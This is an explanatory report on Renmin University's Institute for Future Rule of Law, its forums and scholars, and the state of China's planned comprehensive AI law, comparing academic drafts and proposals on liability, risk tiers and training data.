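# Renmin University's Institute for Future Rule of Law and its forums on AI legislation

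## What is the institute, and what legislation do its forums discuss?

The Institute for Future Rule of Law (未来法治研究院) is a research institute of Renmin University of China Law School in Beijing. It holds forums, salons and seminars on digital law, technology governance and the laws China should write for artificial intelligence. Zhang Jiyu (张吉豫), a professor at the law school, is its executive director.

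The largest open item in Chinese AI legislation is a comprehensive AI law, a single national statute covering the technology as a whole. The State Council, China's cabinet, first listed a draft in its yearly plan in 2023. In November 2026 China still had no such law, and its regulators worked with sectoral rules, each written for one technology or use. A university institute cannot introduce a bill and can only argue about what one should contain. It has the most room to do so while ministries are still deciding.

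### The institute and its people

In July 2026, Zhang was a professor at the law school, executive director of the institute, and executive deputy secretary-general of the Cyber and Information Law Society, according to the agenda of the Society's Beijing conference, the *2026 Conference on Global AI Governance* (2026). The Society is for people who work on internet, data and AI law, and is a section of the China Law Society, the official national association of the legal profession.

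Her fellow officers there include people from outside universities. The Society's president, Jiang Wei, is also vice chairman of the advisory committee of the Supreme People's Court. One vice president, Diao Yunyun, heads legal affairs at the internet company Tencent, and another, Wang Xixin, edits Peking University's law journal. The secretary-general is Zhou Hanhua of Tongji University, and Zhou Hui holds the same rank as Zhang. Through the Society, Zhang, who runs the institute, has access to people such as a court adviser and a lawyer for a company that an AI law would regulate, but this doesn't show whether they adopted any of her ideas.

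Zhang has been interested in the field since at least 2017, when she and Zhang Wenke reported on a Singapore Management University conference for the journal *Frontiers of Law in China* (Zhang and Zhang, 2017, *Future of law conference*). The conference, held that October, covered connected devices, smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) and intelligent machines. At the 2026 conference, the organisers assigned her to moderate the panel on international soft law, which consists of non-binding technical standards and guidelines that companies and states may still follow.

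The institute has probably used other English names. According to *The first summit on 'digital economy and future rule of law'* (2019), a "Law and Technology Institute" of Renmin University and the JD Legal Research Institute held a summit in Beijing on 25 November 2018. The two hosts also released an expert survey, known in China as a blue book, on the rule of law on the internet. Wang Liming, then executive vice president of the university, co-chaired the organisation that drafted it. This is very likely the same institute, because it works in the same field and the summit's title contains the words "future rule of law". That would mean the institute was operating by late 2018.

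Guo Rui's (郭锐) place in the institute's history depends on the same inference. Future Forum's undated profile *Rui GUO* describes him as an associate professor at Renmin, a researcher at its "Institute of Law and Technology" and director of a Center for Social Responsibility and Governance. The profile's heading puts the centre's name directly above the institute's, which suggests that one is part of the other, but the text below lists them as two separate posts. The profile mentions a report from May 2019, so Guo must have held the posts at some point after that date.

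Guo's own work was closely connected to government. He helped write China's first white paper on AI standardisation, published in 2018, and led the drafting of the 2019 report on the ethical risks of AI for a working group of the national standards administration. He appears to have left the law school since then. The Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies' *Rui Guo* records that he "was" a law professor at Renmin and lists him as a visiting scholar at Harvard for 2024–25.

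It is unclear whether Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东) is a member of the institute. He teaches at the same school as Zhang and writes on the institute's subjects, but that does not establish membership. In January 2025 the law journal *法学家* published his article *从网络、个人信息到人工智能* (丁 2025), on how tort law should change for the digital age. The article came out of a state-funded project on the basic concepts of digital law. Its author's note lists him as a professor of the law school and mentions no post at the institute.

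The law school also inaugurated a Legal Technology and Social Governance Laboratory in May 2025, at a forum on AI and dispute resolution, according to Renmin University of China's *The Forum on Artificial Intelligence and Dispute Resolution (2025)* (2025). The laboratory had its own preparatory office and appears to be separate from the institute, though the two are easy to confuse.

### How a Chinese bill becomes law

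Only the National People's Congress, China's national legislature, or its Standing Committee can pass a statute. The Standing Committee passes most of them because it usually meets every two months, while the full congress meets once a year. The State Council's administrative regulations rank just below statutes. Departmental rules rank lower still, and a ministry or an agency such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can issue them on its own authority. Provinces and larger cities also pass local regulations. A comprehensive AI law would be a statute, while most of the rules China has written specifically for AI are departmental rules.

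A statute usually begins as an entry in a legislative plan. The State Council publishes a yearly plan of the bills and regulations its ministries are to prepare. The Standing Committee publishes its own yearly plan, which separates the bills it expects to debate that year from preparatory projects, which still need study and drafting. A listing in either plan gives ministries a reason to start work, but it sets no date for a vote, and bills slip from one year to the next.

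For a government bill, the responsible ministry writes a draft, and the Ministry of Justice reviews it and gathers other departments' views. The State Council then approves the draft and submits it to the Standing Committee, where a minister explains it. For example, when the Standing Committee took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, presented it on the State Council's behalf (张, 2026, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*, *People's Daily*).

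The Standing Committee normally debates a bill at three sessions, which can be months apart. Between sessions, it publishes the draft for comment and its law committee revises the text. Scholars can comment like anyone else, but by then the ministries have already bargained over the main choices. The bill passes if a majority of all the members vote for it, and the president then promulgates it.

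The traffic bill is also relevant because it would create a road-safety regime for self-driving cars. The bill brought one application of AI before the Standing Committee while the government was still preparing the comprehensive AI law.

### The rules already in force

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described the existing system in a July 2026 interview with the *Legal Daily* (法治日报), *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. The Civil Code and the Criminal Law apply to harm done with AI as they do to other harm. Three statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information impose further duties on anyone who handles data, and the legislature has added provisions on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Sectoral rules rank below these statutes.

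The earliest of the three main sets of rules, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which select what people see in news feeds and online shops and assign orders to delivery riders. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and those whose systems can influence public opinion must file details of the algorithm with the regulator. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers faces, voices, pictures and text that software has generated or altered, followed in January 2023. They require providers to label material that might mislead the public.

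The interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to services open to the public in mainland China, but not to systems that a company or laboratory develops without offering them to that public. A provider must use lawfully obtained training data and is responsible for what its service produces. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment. Zhi says narrow rules have already dealt with other problems, including the misuse of facial recognition.

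He calls this style of lawmaking "small, fast and agile" (小快灵). He argues that AI raises different problems in hospitals and banks, so a rule for one industry can be exact where a general statute might offer only broad principles. He also sees court cases and local experiments as material for a later national law. *AI立法地方探路* (October 2026), an article in the state-run news magazine *Outlook* (瞭望), similarly presents local AI legislation as scouting the way for more forward-looking rules on safety.

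But Zhi also identifies gaps in the narrow rules. Developers lack clear rules on owning and trading data, and copyright law does not yet fit the technology well. Liability is unsettled too, and the law should specify who pays when one company builds a model, a second offers it as a service and a third injures someone by using it. Zhi would also move algorithm filing, transparency duties and safety assessments from departmental rules into higher-ranking legislation to give them more authority. These are tasks for a legislature and make up much of the case for a broader law.

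In the same interview, Dai Xin, vice dean of Peking University Law School, said he wants a different kind of statute, a framework with two parts. One part would set out the values and interests the whole industry must attend to, and the other would establish who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Detailed duties could then change with the technology. This statute could come sooner than Zhi's because the legislature would need to know less about AI before passing it.

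Zhi thinks the single law should wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules work. These conditions are sensible, but none has a threshold, so a government could cite them to legislate next year or to delay for ten years.

### The AI law in the legislative plans

The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (July 2017) set national goals for AI and called for laws, regulations and ethical norms to go with it. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee. In March 2024, a group of academics published the scholars' draft, a complete text without legal force.

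In 2025 the State Council dropped the "Artificial Intelligence Law" from its plan and promised instead to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The earlier entry committed ministries to a single law with that title, whereas they could fulfill the new promise with several narrow measures or amendments to existing statutes.

In 2026 the wording partly returned to what it had been. In March, during the annual session of the congress, He Rong said that the government would speed up its research on legislation for AI and other fields. Both yearly plans came out on 11 May. In its plan, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) for the healthy development of AI, as well as laws on shared elements such as data, computing power and algorithms and on important uses. The Standing Committee, which would have to pass the law, did not commit to putting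 it on the agenda. It listed AI among the projects that "relevant parties" should hurry to study and draft, with debate to follow as circumstances allowed. In the *Legal Daily* interview, Zhi reads that entry as a preparatory project.

Since the summer the most explicit statements have come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, told a press conference on 31 July that it would speed up the legislative process for the AI law. He said so at the end of a passage on Chinese open models, their ten billion downloads and the need for AI, a "swift horse", to run both fast and steadily. News outlets punctuated the law's name differently. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) puts it in the marks that Chinese uses for titles, which suggests that a bill of that name exists, while 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* omits them and so refers only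 to a law about AI. Editors probably chose the punctuation, and it is weak evidence of the state of the draft.

Justice ministry officials spoke in more general terms that autumn. Vice minister Li Mingzheng, setting out the ministry's work up to 2030, promised more legislation in "emerging fields" (法治日报, *为推进强国建设与民族复兴提供有力法治保障*, September 2026). Another official, Yang Xiangbin, said at a conference on commercial law that China should press on with AI-related legislation (陈, *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法*, 2026).

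The planning agency returned to the subject on 3 November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said that the government would accelerate "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation to provide the framework for a wider body of AI law. Laws on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses would advance at the same time, together with safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Apart from the word "foundational", the plans for legislation are close to those in the State Council's plan of May. The business news outlet Caixin (财新网), in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), reported no date for a bill and noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI. A text labelled an AI law had appeared in mid-October, but it was a proposal from Zhejiang University.

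## What happens at the forums, and who speaks?

Public reports are easy to find for only one event the institute organised, a November 2018 summit with the online retailer JD.com on the law of the digital economy, where AI was one of several subjects. No similar report has surfaced of a forum, salon or seminar at which the institute debated the comprehensive AI law. It may well have held some. Chinese law schools report many seminars only on the messaging platform WeChat, which search engines cover poorly, and a closed seminar may leave no public report.

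Firmer evidence also suggests that the "Law and Technology Institute" in the English report of the summit is the Institute for Future Rule of Law. University of Macau's conference list, *Keynote Speakers*, gives Zhang Jiyu's post as executive director of the Law and Technology Institute. The match is still an inference, but Renmin is unlikely to have two such institutes with the same executive director.

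The name was in use a year before the summit. In their 2017 report on the Singapore conference, Zhang and Zhang gave "Law and Technology Institute of Renmin Law School" as the affiliation of two guests, Zhang Jiyu herself and Ding Xiaodong. Both were then associate professors. So Ding very probably belonged to the institute in 2017, whether or not he still does.

### The 2018 summit with JD.com

JD took part in the summit through its legal research institute and had a large role in the blue book released there. According to *The first summit on 'digital economy and future rule of law'*, Long Yu, JD's general counsel and head of human resources, co-chaired the drafting organisation with Wang Liming of Renmin. Wang Yi, then dean of the law school, and Jiao Jiao, head of JD's legal department, led the drafting.

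The blue book has five parts, on e-commerce, data governance, competition on the internet, AI and equality. It started from the premise that the digital economy had changed the commercial system of the industrial age and raised problems that needed new rules. The two institutes wanted those rules to rest on the widest possible agreement, which they called the "maximum common denominator". They recommended removing barriers to information, narrowing the digital divide and letting more people share in the digital economy. Hardly anyone would object to these aims, so they test agreement less than would a question on which a platform and its regulator have opposite interests, such as who pays when an algorithm causes harm.

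JD sells goods online and runs a marketplace for other merchants. It had a lot at stake because China's E-Commerce Law, due to take effect on 1 January 2019, five weeks after the summit, put new duties on such platforms. The partnership gave the scholars access to JD's knowledge of the business and let JD help write a survey that carried a leading law school's name. Because Wang Yi and Jiao Jiao ran the drafting together, it is hard to separate the scholars' recommendations from the company's.

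Zhang Wenxian, a vice president of the China Law Society, gave a speech on what "future rule of law" means. He described the coming society as smart, shared and full of risk, and he wanted lawyers to study and plan its law strategically. His idea is closer to a slogan than a programme, but it favours working out the law ahead of the technology. China's sectoral rules on AI, by contrast, have mostly dealt with problems that regulators could already see.

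Other participants, from China and abroad, discussed big data, AI, intellectual property and market competition.

### Other events at Renmin and around it

The law school, the university's central administration and outside partners also hold events on digital law, which are easily mistaken for the institute's. The closest to the institute's work was an April 2026 seminar on how unfair competition law applies to AI. According to Renmin University of China's notice, *Unfair Competition Law in the Digital World* (2026), Ansgar Ohly, a law professor at the University of Munich, gave the main talk. Zhang Jiyu was one of five panellists, alongside Liu Yinliang of Peking University, Jiang Ge of Tsinghua University, Li Tao of the Central University of Finance and Economics and Jin Haijun of Renmin. The notice does not list an organiser.

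The subject matters to AI companies because they need large amounts of other people's data. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids a business from obtaining a rival's data by fraud, coercion or getting around technical protections. Courts will have to decide when collecting training data falls under that ban, and they can do so without waiting for an AI law.

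The law school has also brought students into the discussion. In 2018 it sponsored a one-day forum with Indiana University's McKinney School of Law on the digital world's challenge to law. The agenda, Renmin University of China Law School's *2018 International Forum for Law Students* (2018), lists Meng Yanbei of Renmin as chair of the opening, with a welcome from Wang Yi and an address by Aoki Hitoshi of Hitotsubashi University in Japan. In 2019 Renmin researchers met colleagues from Sydney, Harvard and Geneva to discuss the opportunities and risks that AI brings to law, according to the University of Sydney's *AI and the future of law*.

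Jia (2021) reported in *Webinar for Artificial Intelligence and the Future Rule of Law* that the Social Sciences Universities Network organised a webinar called "Artificial Intelligence and the Future Rule of Law". Its title shares the phrase "Future Rule of Law" with the institute's name, but that is too little to connect the webinar with the institute.

The university itself hosted two much larger events. One was the Cyber Law Forum at the 2024 World Internet Conference, a yearly gathering in the town of Wuzhen that drew more than 1,800 people that year. According to Renmin University of China's *RUC Co-organizes the 2024 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit*, the university also hosted a forum on financial technology there. In October 2025, nearly 200 foreign guests from 37 countries and regions and more than 600 Chinese participants attended a forum of law school deans at Renmin.

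The theme of the deans' forum was the rule of law in the age of AI, and the reported speeches were mainly about the legal profession and cooperation between law schools. Djoomart Otorbaev, a former prime minister of Kyrgyzstan, said that AI would reshape the profession without eliminating it. Ignacio Tirado, who heads UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works to harmonise private law, promised further work with the law school. Lin Shangli, the university's president, hoped that legal scholars would use the meeting to discuss advanced research, according to Renmin University of China's *RUC holds 4th International Forum for Deans and Jurists*. At that size and with that range of guests, the forum was better suited to making contacts than to debating the clauses of a Chinese bill.

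| Date | Event | Organisers | Format | The institute's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2018 | International Forum for Law Students | Renmin law school and Indiana University's McKinney School of Law | Student forum | None known |
| 25 November 2018 | Digital Economy and Future Rule of Law | The institute (as "Law and Technology Institute") and JD Legal Research Institute | Summit | Co-organiser |
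| 2019 | AI and the future of law | Not known | Meeting of researchers from four universities | None known |
| By March 2021 | Artificial Intelligence and the Future Rule of Law | Social Sciences Universities Network | Webinar | None known |
| November 2024 | Cyber Law Forum, Wuzhen | Renmin University | Forum within a larger conference | None known |
| 17 May 2025 | Artificial Intelligence and Dispute Resolution | Renmin law school and the preparatory office of its new laboratory, with Hangzhou Hanzi Information Technology | Half-day forum | None known |
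| 3–4 October 2025 | International Forum of Law School Deans and Jurists | Renmin University as the venue | International conference | None known |
| 17 April 2026 | Unfair Competition Law in the Digital World | Not stated | Talk and panel | Zhang Jiyu on the panel |
| 25 July 2026 | Conference on Global AI Governance | Cyber and Information Law Society, with the University of International Business and Economics | Conference with parallel panels | Zhang Jiyu as a panel moderator |

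### The May 2025 forum on AI and disputes

Of these events, the forum on AI and dispute resolution has the fullest published record. It was about how courts, mediators and lawyers should use AI, which is only one part of what an AI law might cover. Jiang Wei of the Cyber and Information Law Society opened by calling for a way to balance new technology with legal principle, efficiency with fair access, and Chinese law with international rules.

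The first speakers presented tools. Fang Ming, chairman of Hangzhou Hanzi, the company that co-organised the forum, described its system for handling large batches of similar cases, such as small financial claims and traffic accidents. He said that AI had made such systems much cheaper and quicker to build, so a mediation service could have one fitted to its own region or industry. But he said that disputes only really get resolved if the human mediators are well trained and well managed.

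Huang Yan, vice president of a district court in Nantong, presented her court's system for assisting judges. Wang Shuo, a lawyer from Liaoning province, showed software he had developed for labour disputes. It collects the facts through questions, analyses the case, tells the user what evidence to gather and then writes the court documents. He hoped that lawyers' systems would one day connect to those of the courts. Renmin University of China's account of the forum includes no error rates or measured time savings for any of the three tools, so its only support for the claims of efficiency is the statements of people who built or use the tools.

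The scholars who followed were more cautious. Wang Chenguang of Tsinghua University listed five points at which such a system can go wrong:

- its designers may treat law as mere text and leave out legal reasoning;
- its data may carry hidden ethical, cultural and economic assumptions;
- its users may give it the wrong instructions;
- its decisions may depart from human values;
- its operators may fail to keep it up to date.

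A rule on training data would help only with the second of these. The third depends on the judge or clerk using the system, so a law would have to address it by training them or by placing duties on the courts.

Hu Changming of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued that legal norms are often uncertain, that facts vary endlessly, and that judicial reasoning is complex and includes value judgments. He thought AI could serve a judge as an "external brain", an "avatar" or a "senior consultant", but would struggle to take over the value judgments. An AI law that followed this view would need to require a human judge to make the decision, and would need some way to tell whether the judge had considered the AI's advice or simply signed it.

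Two Renmin professors, Deng Jinting and Fan Yu, differed over how much legal scholarship needs to change. Deng showed how to turn legal rules into flowcharts that a computer can execute, and she wanted law schools to teach computational thinking. Fan also favoured using AI, which she said could make up for human limits and prevent simple mistakes in court. But she thought that the basic theories of law remained fairly stable, and she wanted scholars to research practical operation and resist inventing new concepts for the digital age. The two positions are compatible for routine matters, where a flowchart is a practical aid. They conflict in hard cases, because anyone who writes a vague standard as a series of yes-or-no steps decides part of what it means.

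Fan also asked why China has so many lawsuits. She said many countries have set up institutions that keep certain kinds of dispute out of court. She accepted that better technology might be the practical course for China at present, but urged the audience to look at the deeper reasons for the growth in litigation. This was the most serious challenge to the tools shown that afternoon, because software that clears cases faster doesn't address why people sue, and it could lead to more lawsuits if it makes suing cheaper.

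The dean, Yang Dong, said the law school would soon release its own large language model for law involving foreign parties. The account contains no proposal for the comprehensive AI law.

### The July 2026 conference

The conference held by the China Law Society's Cyber and Information Law Society was more closely related to legislation. Its theme was a "global compact for the intelligent age", and it brought together Chinese and foreign legal scholars, judges and people from technology companies. The morning agenda consisted of opening remarks and keynote speeches.

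In *2026人工智能全球治理会议在京举行*, a report for the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, Liu (2026) summarised two of the opening speeches. Wang Hongxiang, the executive vice president of the China Law Society, said that AI changes quickly, has many uses and affects long chains of people, and so creates problems that are new to traditional legal institutions. Jiang Wei pointed to the spread of AI agents, systems that can make some decisions on their own, and said that legal governance had to become better at anticipating problems, adapting to change and coordinating between authorities.

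Jiang asked the participants to work on cross-border data, liability for harm and new kinds of risk. He also proposed that they explore how countries could jointly supervise cross-border platforms and recognise each other's AI safety standards. A company whose system had passed the tests in one country would then not have to repeat them all in another. That would save money, but it would be safe only if the tests measured the same things and each government trusted the other's testers. Technical standards are also part of the soft law that Zhang Jiyu's panel was to discuss, and countries can agree on them well before any of them has passed an AI statute.

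In Liu's report, neither speaker mentioned a timetable for China's own AI law, although both legislative plans had listed AI legislation only two months earlier. As at Renmin the year before, the event also included a software presentation, this time of Legal Compass, a legal language model from the host university.

### Forums at other universities

Peking University's digital law forum on 8 June 2024 had guests from the offices that would write and enforce an AI law. No available report shows such guests at the institute's events. Peking University Law School listed Yang Heqing, who directed the economic law office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, and Li Changxi, who headed the Cyberspace Administration's internet law bureau. Yang's commission does the detailed work on bills before the Standing Committee, and Li's agency led the writing of the interim measures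 on generative AI. The forum covered AI legislation and also marked the opening of the university's Center for Digital Law. It took place three months after the scholars' draft appeared.

Tongji University in Shanghai holds a regular series of symposiums on AI and law. Tongji's law school and a Shanghai centre for the social governance of AI jointly hosted the fifth, on 6 June 2026, with the theme "AI Agent Safety and AI Legislation". Participants came from Tsinghua, Beihang, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities and from companies, according to Fudan University's *AI Agent Safety and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026). The theme was much narrower than that of the institute's 2018 summit. A rule drafted for a system that only answers questions may not fit an agent that can also make payments or delete files.

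China University of Political Science and Law drew a more international group to its two-day symposium on data and AI law, which opened on 24 October 2026. Speakers and guests came from ten countries and the United Nations trade and development body. They discussed personalised pricing, product liability for AI, the ethical risks of humanlike agents and platforms that favour their own goods. The programme also covered prosecutors' use of data analysis and the AI laws of other regions, including Latin America and Central Asia. The hosts released two products at the opening, one for research on platforms' rules and another for checking whether measures respect fair competition, the *Legal Daily* reported in *聚中外法治智慧 绘数智治理蓝图* (2026).

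Fewer engineers appear in these programmes than lawyers, judges or company executives, but Renmin scholars have met them elsewhere. Microsoft listed Renmin's Guo Rui among the speakers at a 2023 workshop on governing large AI models, with the computer scientist Xia Hu of Rice University and an inventor with more than a hundred patents. Guo was then on the national standards subcommittee for AI, where technical knowledge is directly useful.

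The same senior people appear at forums run by different hosts. Jiang Wei was a guest at Peking University in 2024, spoke at Renmin in 2025 and opened his own society's conference in 2026. Wang Yi, who helped direct the 2018 blue book, attended the Peking forum as a vice president of Renmin. Shi Jianzhong also attended, and in 2026 he chaired the opening of the symposium at China University of Political Science and Law. The circle is small enough that a Renmin scholar can put an argument to an official of the legislature at another university's forum. If that argument later appeared in a bill, a list of the institute's own events would not reliably show where the drafters had heard it.

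## What have the institute's scholars argued, and did it reach the drafters?

Zhang Jiyu and Ding Xiaodong each published a paper on governing AI in a major Chinese law journal in 2024. Zhang wrote about how the law should help developers and regulators, and Ding wrote about the mistakes China would make by copying the European Union's AI Act. Ding identifies himself as the institute's deputy director in the translator's note to his Chinese translation of the Act, *欧盟《人工智能法》译文全文* (2024). His first degree was in electronic and communications engineering, and he later earned doctorates in law from Peking University and Yale.

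### Zhang Jiyu's "enabling" governance

In *赋能型人工智能治理的理念确立与机制构建* (2024), Zhang argues that China urgently needs to get better at AI research, risk control, government supervision and international cooperation, and that companies' self-regulation and public scrutiny are also too weak. She concludes that the first task of governance is to increase the capacity to develop safe and trustworthy AI. She calls this "enabling" governance (赋能型治理). Its core principles are that AI should serve people and that governance should favour development.

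Zhang's most concrete proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it has taken certain steps. Chinese law already has one for internet platforms, which can avoid liability for a user's infringing post by removing it after a complaint. She wants a version suited to AI. She also wants regulators to stay in contact with companies, adjust their demands as the technology changes, and reward good conduct. She proposes insurance against AI safety failures as part of the social protection around the technology.

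The main difficulty with a safe harbour is that if a developer has taken every required step and its system still injures someone, that person may have to bear the loss with no one to sue. Zhang's insurance proposal partly answers this, but ordinary liability insurance wouldn't be enough, because it pays only what the insured company owes, which here would be nothing. The insurance would have to pay victims directly, regardless of fault. Zhang classes it as a form of social security, which is consistent with direct payment, but developers would have little reason to pay premiums against claims the law had already barred.

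The required steps are also harder to define. A platform can delete an infringing post, but when a language model gives bad medical advice, there is no single item to delete, and the developer may not know which change would prevent the next mistake.

Among China's existing tools, algorithm filing comes closest to the supervision Zhang describes. *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary on the 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, presents filing as a flexible measure that gives the regulator information, tells the public something about the algorithm and encourages companies to manage themselves. It gives national security as the reason for the duty to file. CSIS, a Washington research organisation that translated the commentary, attributes it to the Cyberspace Administration of China. The commentary's reasoning resembles Zhang's, but the resemblance is not enough to show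 that the reasoning came from her.

Two articles criticize algorithm filing. Liu Tianlong, in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025), argues that its legal nature is disputed, that companies cannot tell exactly what they must file and that no proper mechanism exists for disclosing the information. Without one, the public does not learn what companies have told the regulator. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* faults the agencies for not fully performing their own duties. It proposes requiring them to accept and check filings by a set procedure, follow up with random inspections and share the results between departments. That would make filing more reliable but somewhat less flexible.

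### Ding Xiaodong and the EU's risk tiers

The EU's Act sorts AI systems into prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk, with separate provisions for generative AI and large models. In *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), Ding sees some sense in this grading but calls it unscientific and rigid. He also sees a tension in a law that covers both unsafe products and threats to fundamental rights. Engineers can test whether a driverless car brakes in time, for example, but no similar test settles whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly. Ding attributes the Act's problems to its attempt to regulate all AI risk uniformly.

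Ding wants China to regulate by scenario instead. The rules would depend on the industry and the existing legal relationship, and apply to whoever uses the AI or to the product that contains it. Companies that supply AI systems would mostly regulate themselves, except where national security or major public safety was at stake. He would also treat government bodies differently from businesses. For harm that businesses cause, he would rely mainly on tort law, under which an injured person sues for compensation afterwards.

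This spares regulators from guessing in advance how dangerous each kind of system will be. But a tort claim needs a victim who knows about the harm and can show who caused it. Guo Rui, the former Renmin professor, said in an interview for the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Legal Challenges in the Age of AI and U.S.–China Relations* that gaps in responsibility appear when people and algorithms make decisions together. One of his examples was an exchange where AI agents trade cryptocurrency by themselves.

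Ding's scheme addresses the gravest dangers by keeping advance regulation for public safety. It is weakest where a private company's system does a little harm to many people. If a lender's software wrongly turns down thousands of applicants, few will learn why, and hardly any will find a lawsuit worth the cost. Ding's approach to AI depends heavily on the success of tort law reform, which he took up in his January 2025 article.

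Other scholars reject rigid tiers without going as far. *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024), by Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, draws on the EU's experience to recommend a statute with a general part and specific parts, under which regulators would adjust their demands to the scenario. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, objects to building a law around any list of risks. The essay argues that the main problem is a mismatch between what a system can do and the intelligence that guides it, and that the law should fit both to the task. A regulator would then have to measure that intelligence, which is much harder than checking whether a hospital uses a system.

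### One law or several?

Ding argues against a single scale of risk but leaves room for a single statute. The argument is close to Zhi Zhenfeng's preference, in the *Legal Daily* interview, for sectoral rules first. Ding could also accept Dai Xin's framework statute, which could leave medical rules to health officials and banking rules to financial ones. Zhang's programme doesn't depend on the choice between sectoral rules and a single statute either, because lawmakers could put a safe harbour in a comprehensive AI law or add it to existing statutes.

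Even a leading advocate of a comprehensive law has defended the narrow rules. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, who led the scholars' draft, wrote in *China Daily* in April 2026 that good governance may depend "less on a unified grand design" than on responding to new risks and refining the tools. She still expected China to move towards a more comprehensive framework. The disagreement is mostly about timing and how much a first statute should settle.

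The scholars disagree less about whether the law should promote AI or restrain it. Zhi wants lawmakers to give innovation a prominent place and to let companies test products under supervision, with some tolerance for mistakes. Dai would also leave room for trial and error, but with social protections to keep the public's trust. Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law makes the firmest case for restraint in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of short articles by him, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues. He would make safety one of the law's basic purposes and forbid some uses, such as software that monitors people's emotions at work or school. Yet he too warns against controls strict enough to stifle the technology.

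### The two academic drafts

Neither of the two best-known proposals for an AI statute came from Renmin. The scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), lists seven drafters: Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun, Cheng Ying, Zhao Jingwu, Han Xuzhi, Zheng Zhifeng and Xu Xiaoben. Six work at universities other than Renmin. Cheng is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, and so is closer to government than her co-authors.

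The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led work on the Model AI Law. Its experts released a first version in August 2023 and had reached version 2.0 by the following spring. Zhou Hui, who explained that version in the 2024 collection, is probably Zhang Jiyu's fellow officer in the Cyber and Information Law Society. He mentions a drafting group but does not name its members, so it may have included a Renmin scholar.

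| | Scholars' draft | Model AI Law 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main control | Extra duties for "key AI", such as risk assessment and emergency plans | A licence for activities on a "negative list" |
| Other AI | Lighter duties, with grades that regulators can revise | Filing for services above a set number of users |
| Free open-source AI | Exempt | Reduced or no liability under certain conditions |
| Training on protected works | Free use without permission if it meets set conditions | Special rules for fair use and statutory licences |

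Zhou's group chose the negative list because it feared that vague risk grades would leave companies unsure of their duties and raise their costs. This concern is close to Ding's complaint about the EU, though the remedy is different. Companies could check the list to see whether they needed a licence, but officials would still have to write it in advance for the whole country. The group also wanted a single AI authority so that companies wouldn't be regulated by several agencies at once.

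### A medical chatbot under two approaches

The "key AI" rule in the scholars' draft shows how those scholars differ from Ding. Suppose one company trains a large language model, and a software firm uses it to build a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care. A private hospital puts the chatbot on its website. The chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait until morning, and the delay damages his heart.

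Zhang Linghan explains that key AI includes systems with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity. The chatbot would very likely qualify, so the software firm would have had to assess and disclose its risks before the man used it. Foundation models above a certain level of capability also count as key AI, whatever people use them for, so the company that trained the model might have had similar duties. The software firm would be legally responsible for the injury because it built on the other company's model. The model company would owe only an appropriate duty of care.

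Under Ding's approach, health regulators would set the rules for the chatbot as a medical product or for the hospital as its user. The model company would regulate itself unless its model threatened national security or major public safety. The patient would sue in tort, and a court would decide who was at fault.

If the health regulators had already written strict rules for such chatbots, the patient would have much the same protection under either approach. If they had written none, under Ding's approach he could only sue, while the key AI rule would still have required precautions. The drawback of this general rule is that the model company would have to comply even if nobody ever used its model for anything dangerous.

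### Training data

Developers need huge amounts of text and images, much of which other people own. Cheng Ying reports that Chinese companies train their models mostly on foreign open datasets. Chinese datasets rely heavily on government portals and news sites, and intellectual property law keeps developers from using better material such as the academic database CNKI.

Li Mingxuan, a lecturer at Renmin's School of Interdisciplinary Studies, makes an economic case for free use of training data in *论大模型训练数据的合理使用* (2025). Li argues that the market fails because the data has so many owners, and its use is so hard to trace, that a developer cannot buy all the permissions it needs. Li concludes that free use would then benefit society and would not usually harm the owners' market interests. It isn't clear that Li belongs to the institute.

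The argument is strong for millions of scattered web pages but weaker for a large database whose operator is easy to find. A developer could negotiate with that operator, and a rule of free use would remove the developer's reason to pay. Article 24 of the scholars' draft partly accounts for this. It lets a developer train on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the new use differs from the data's original purpose, does not interfere with its normal use and does not unreasonably harm its owner. The developer must also clearly mark the source. Courts would still have to decide whether losing a possible licence fee counts as unreasonable harm. A statutory licence, which the Model AI Law's experts also considered, would avoid some of that dispute because it normally lets a developer use a work without permission but requires payment.

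### Links to officials

Funding is the clearest link between the institute's research and the central government. The science ministry funded both Zhang's paper and Ding's under its 2022 programme. The grant numbers differ only in the last digit, so the two papers probably came from the same project. Zhang also had a grant from the education ministry. The ministries evidently thought the subject worth funding, but the grants do not show that officials used the results.

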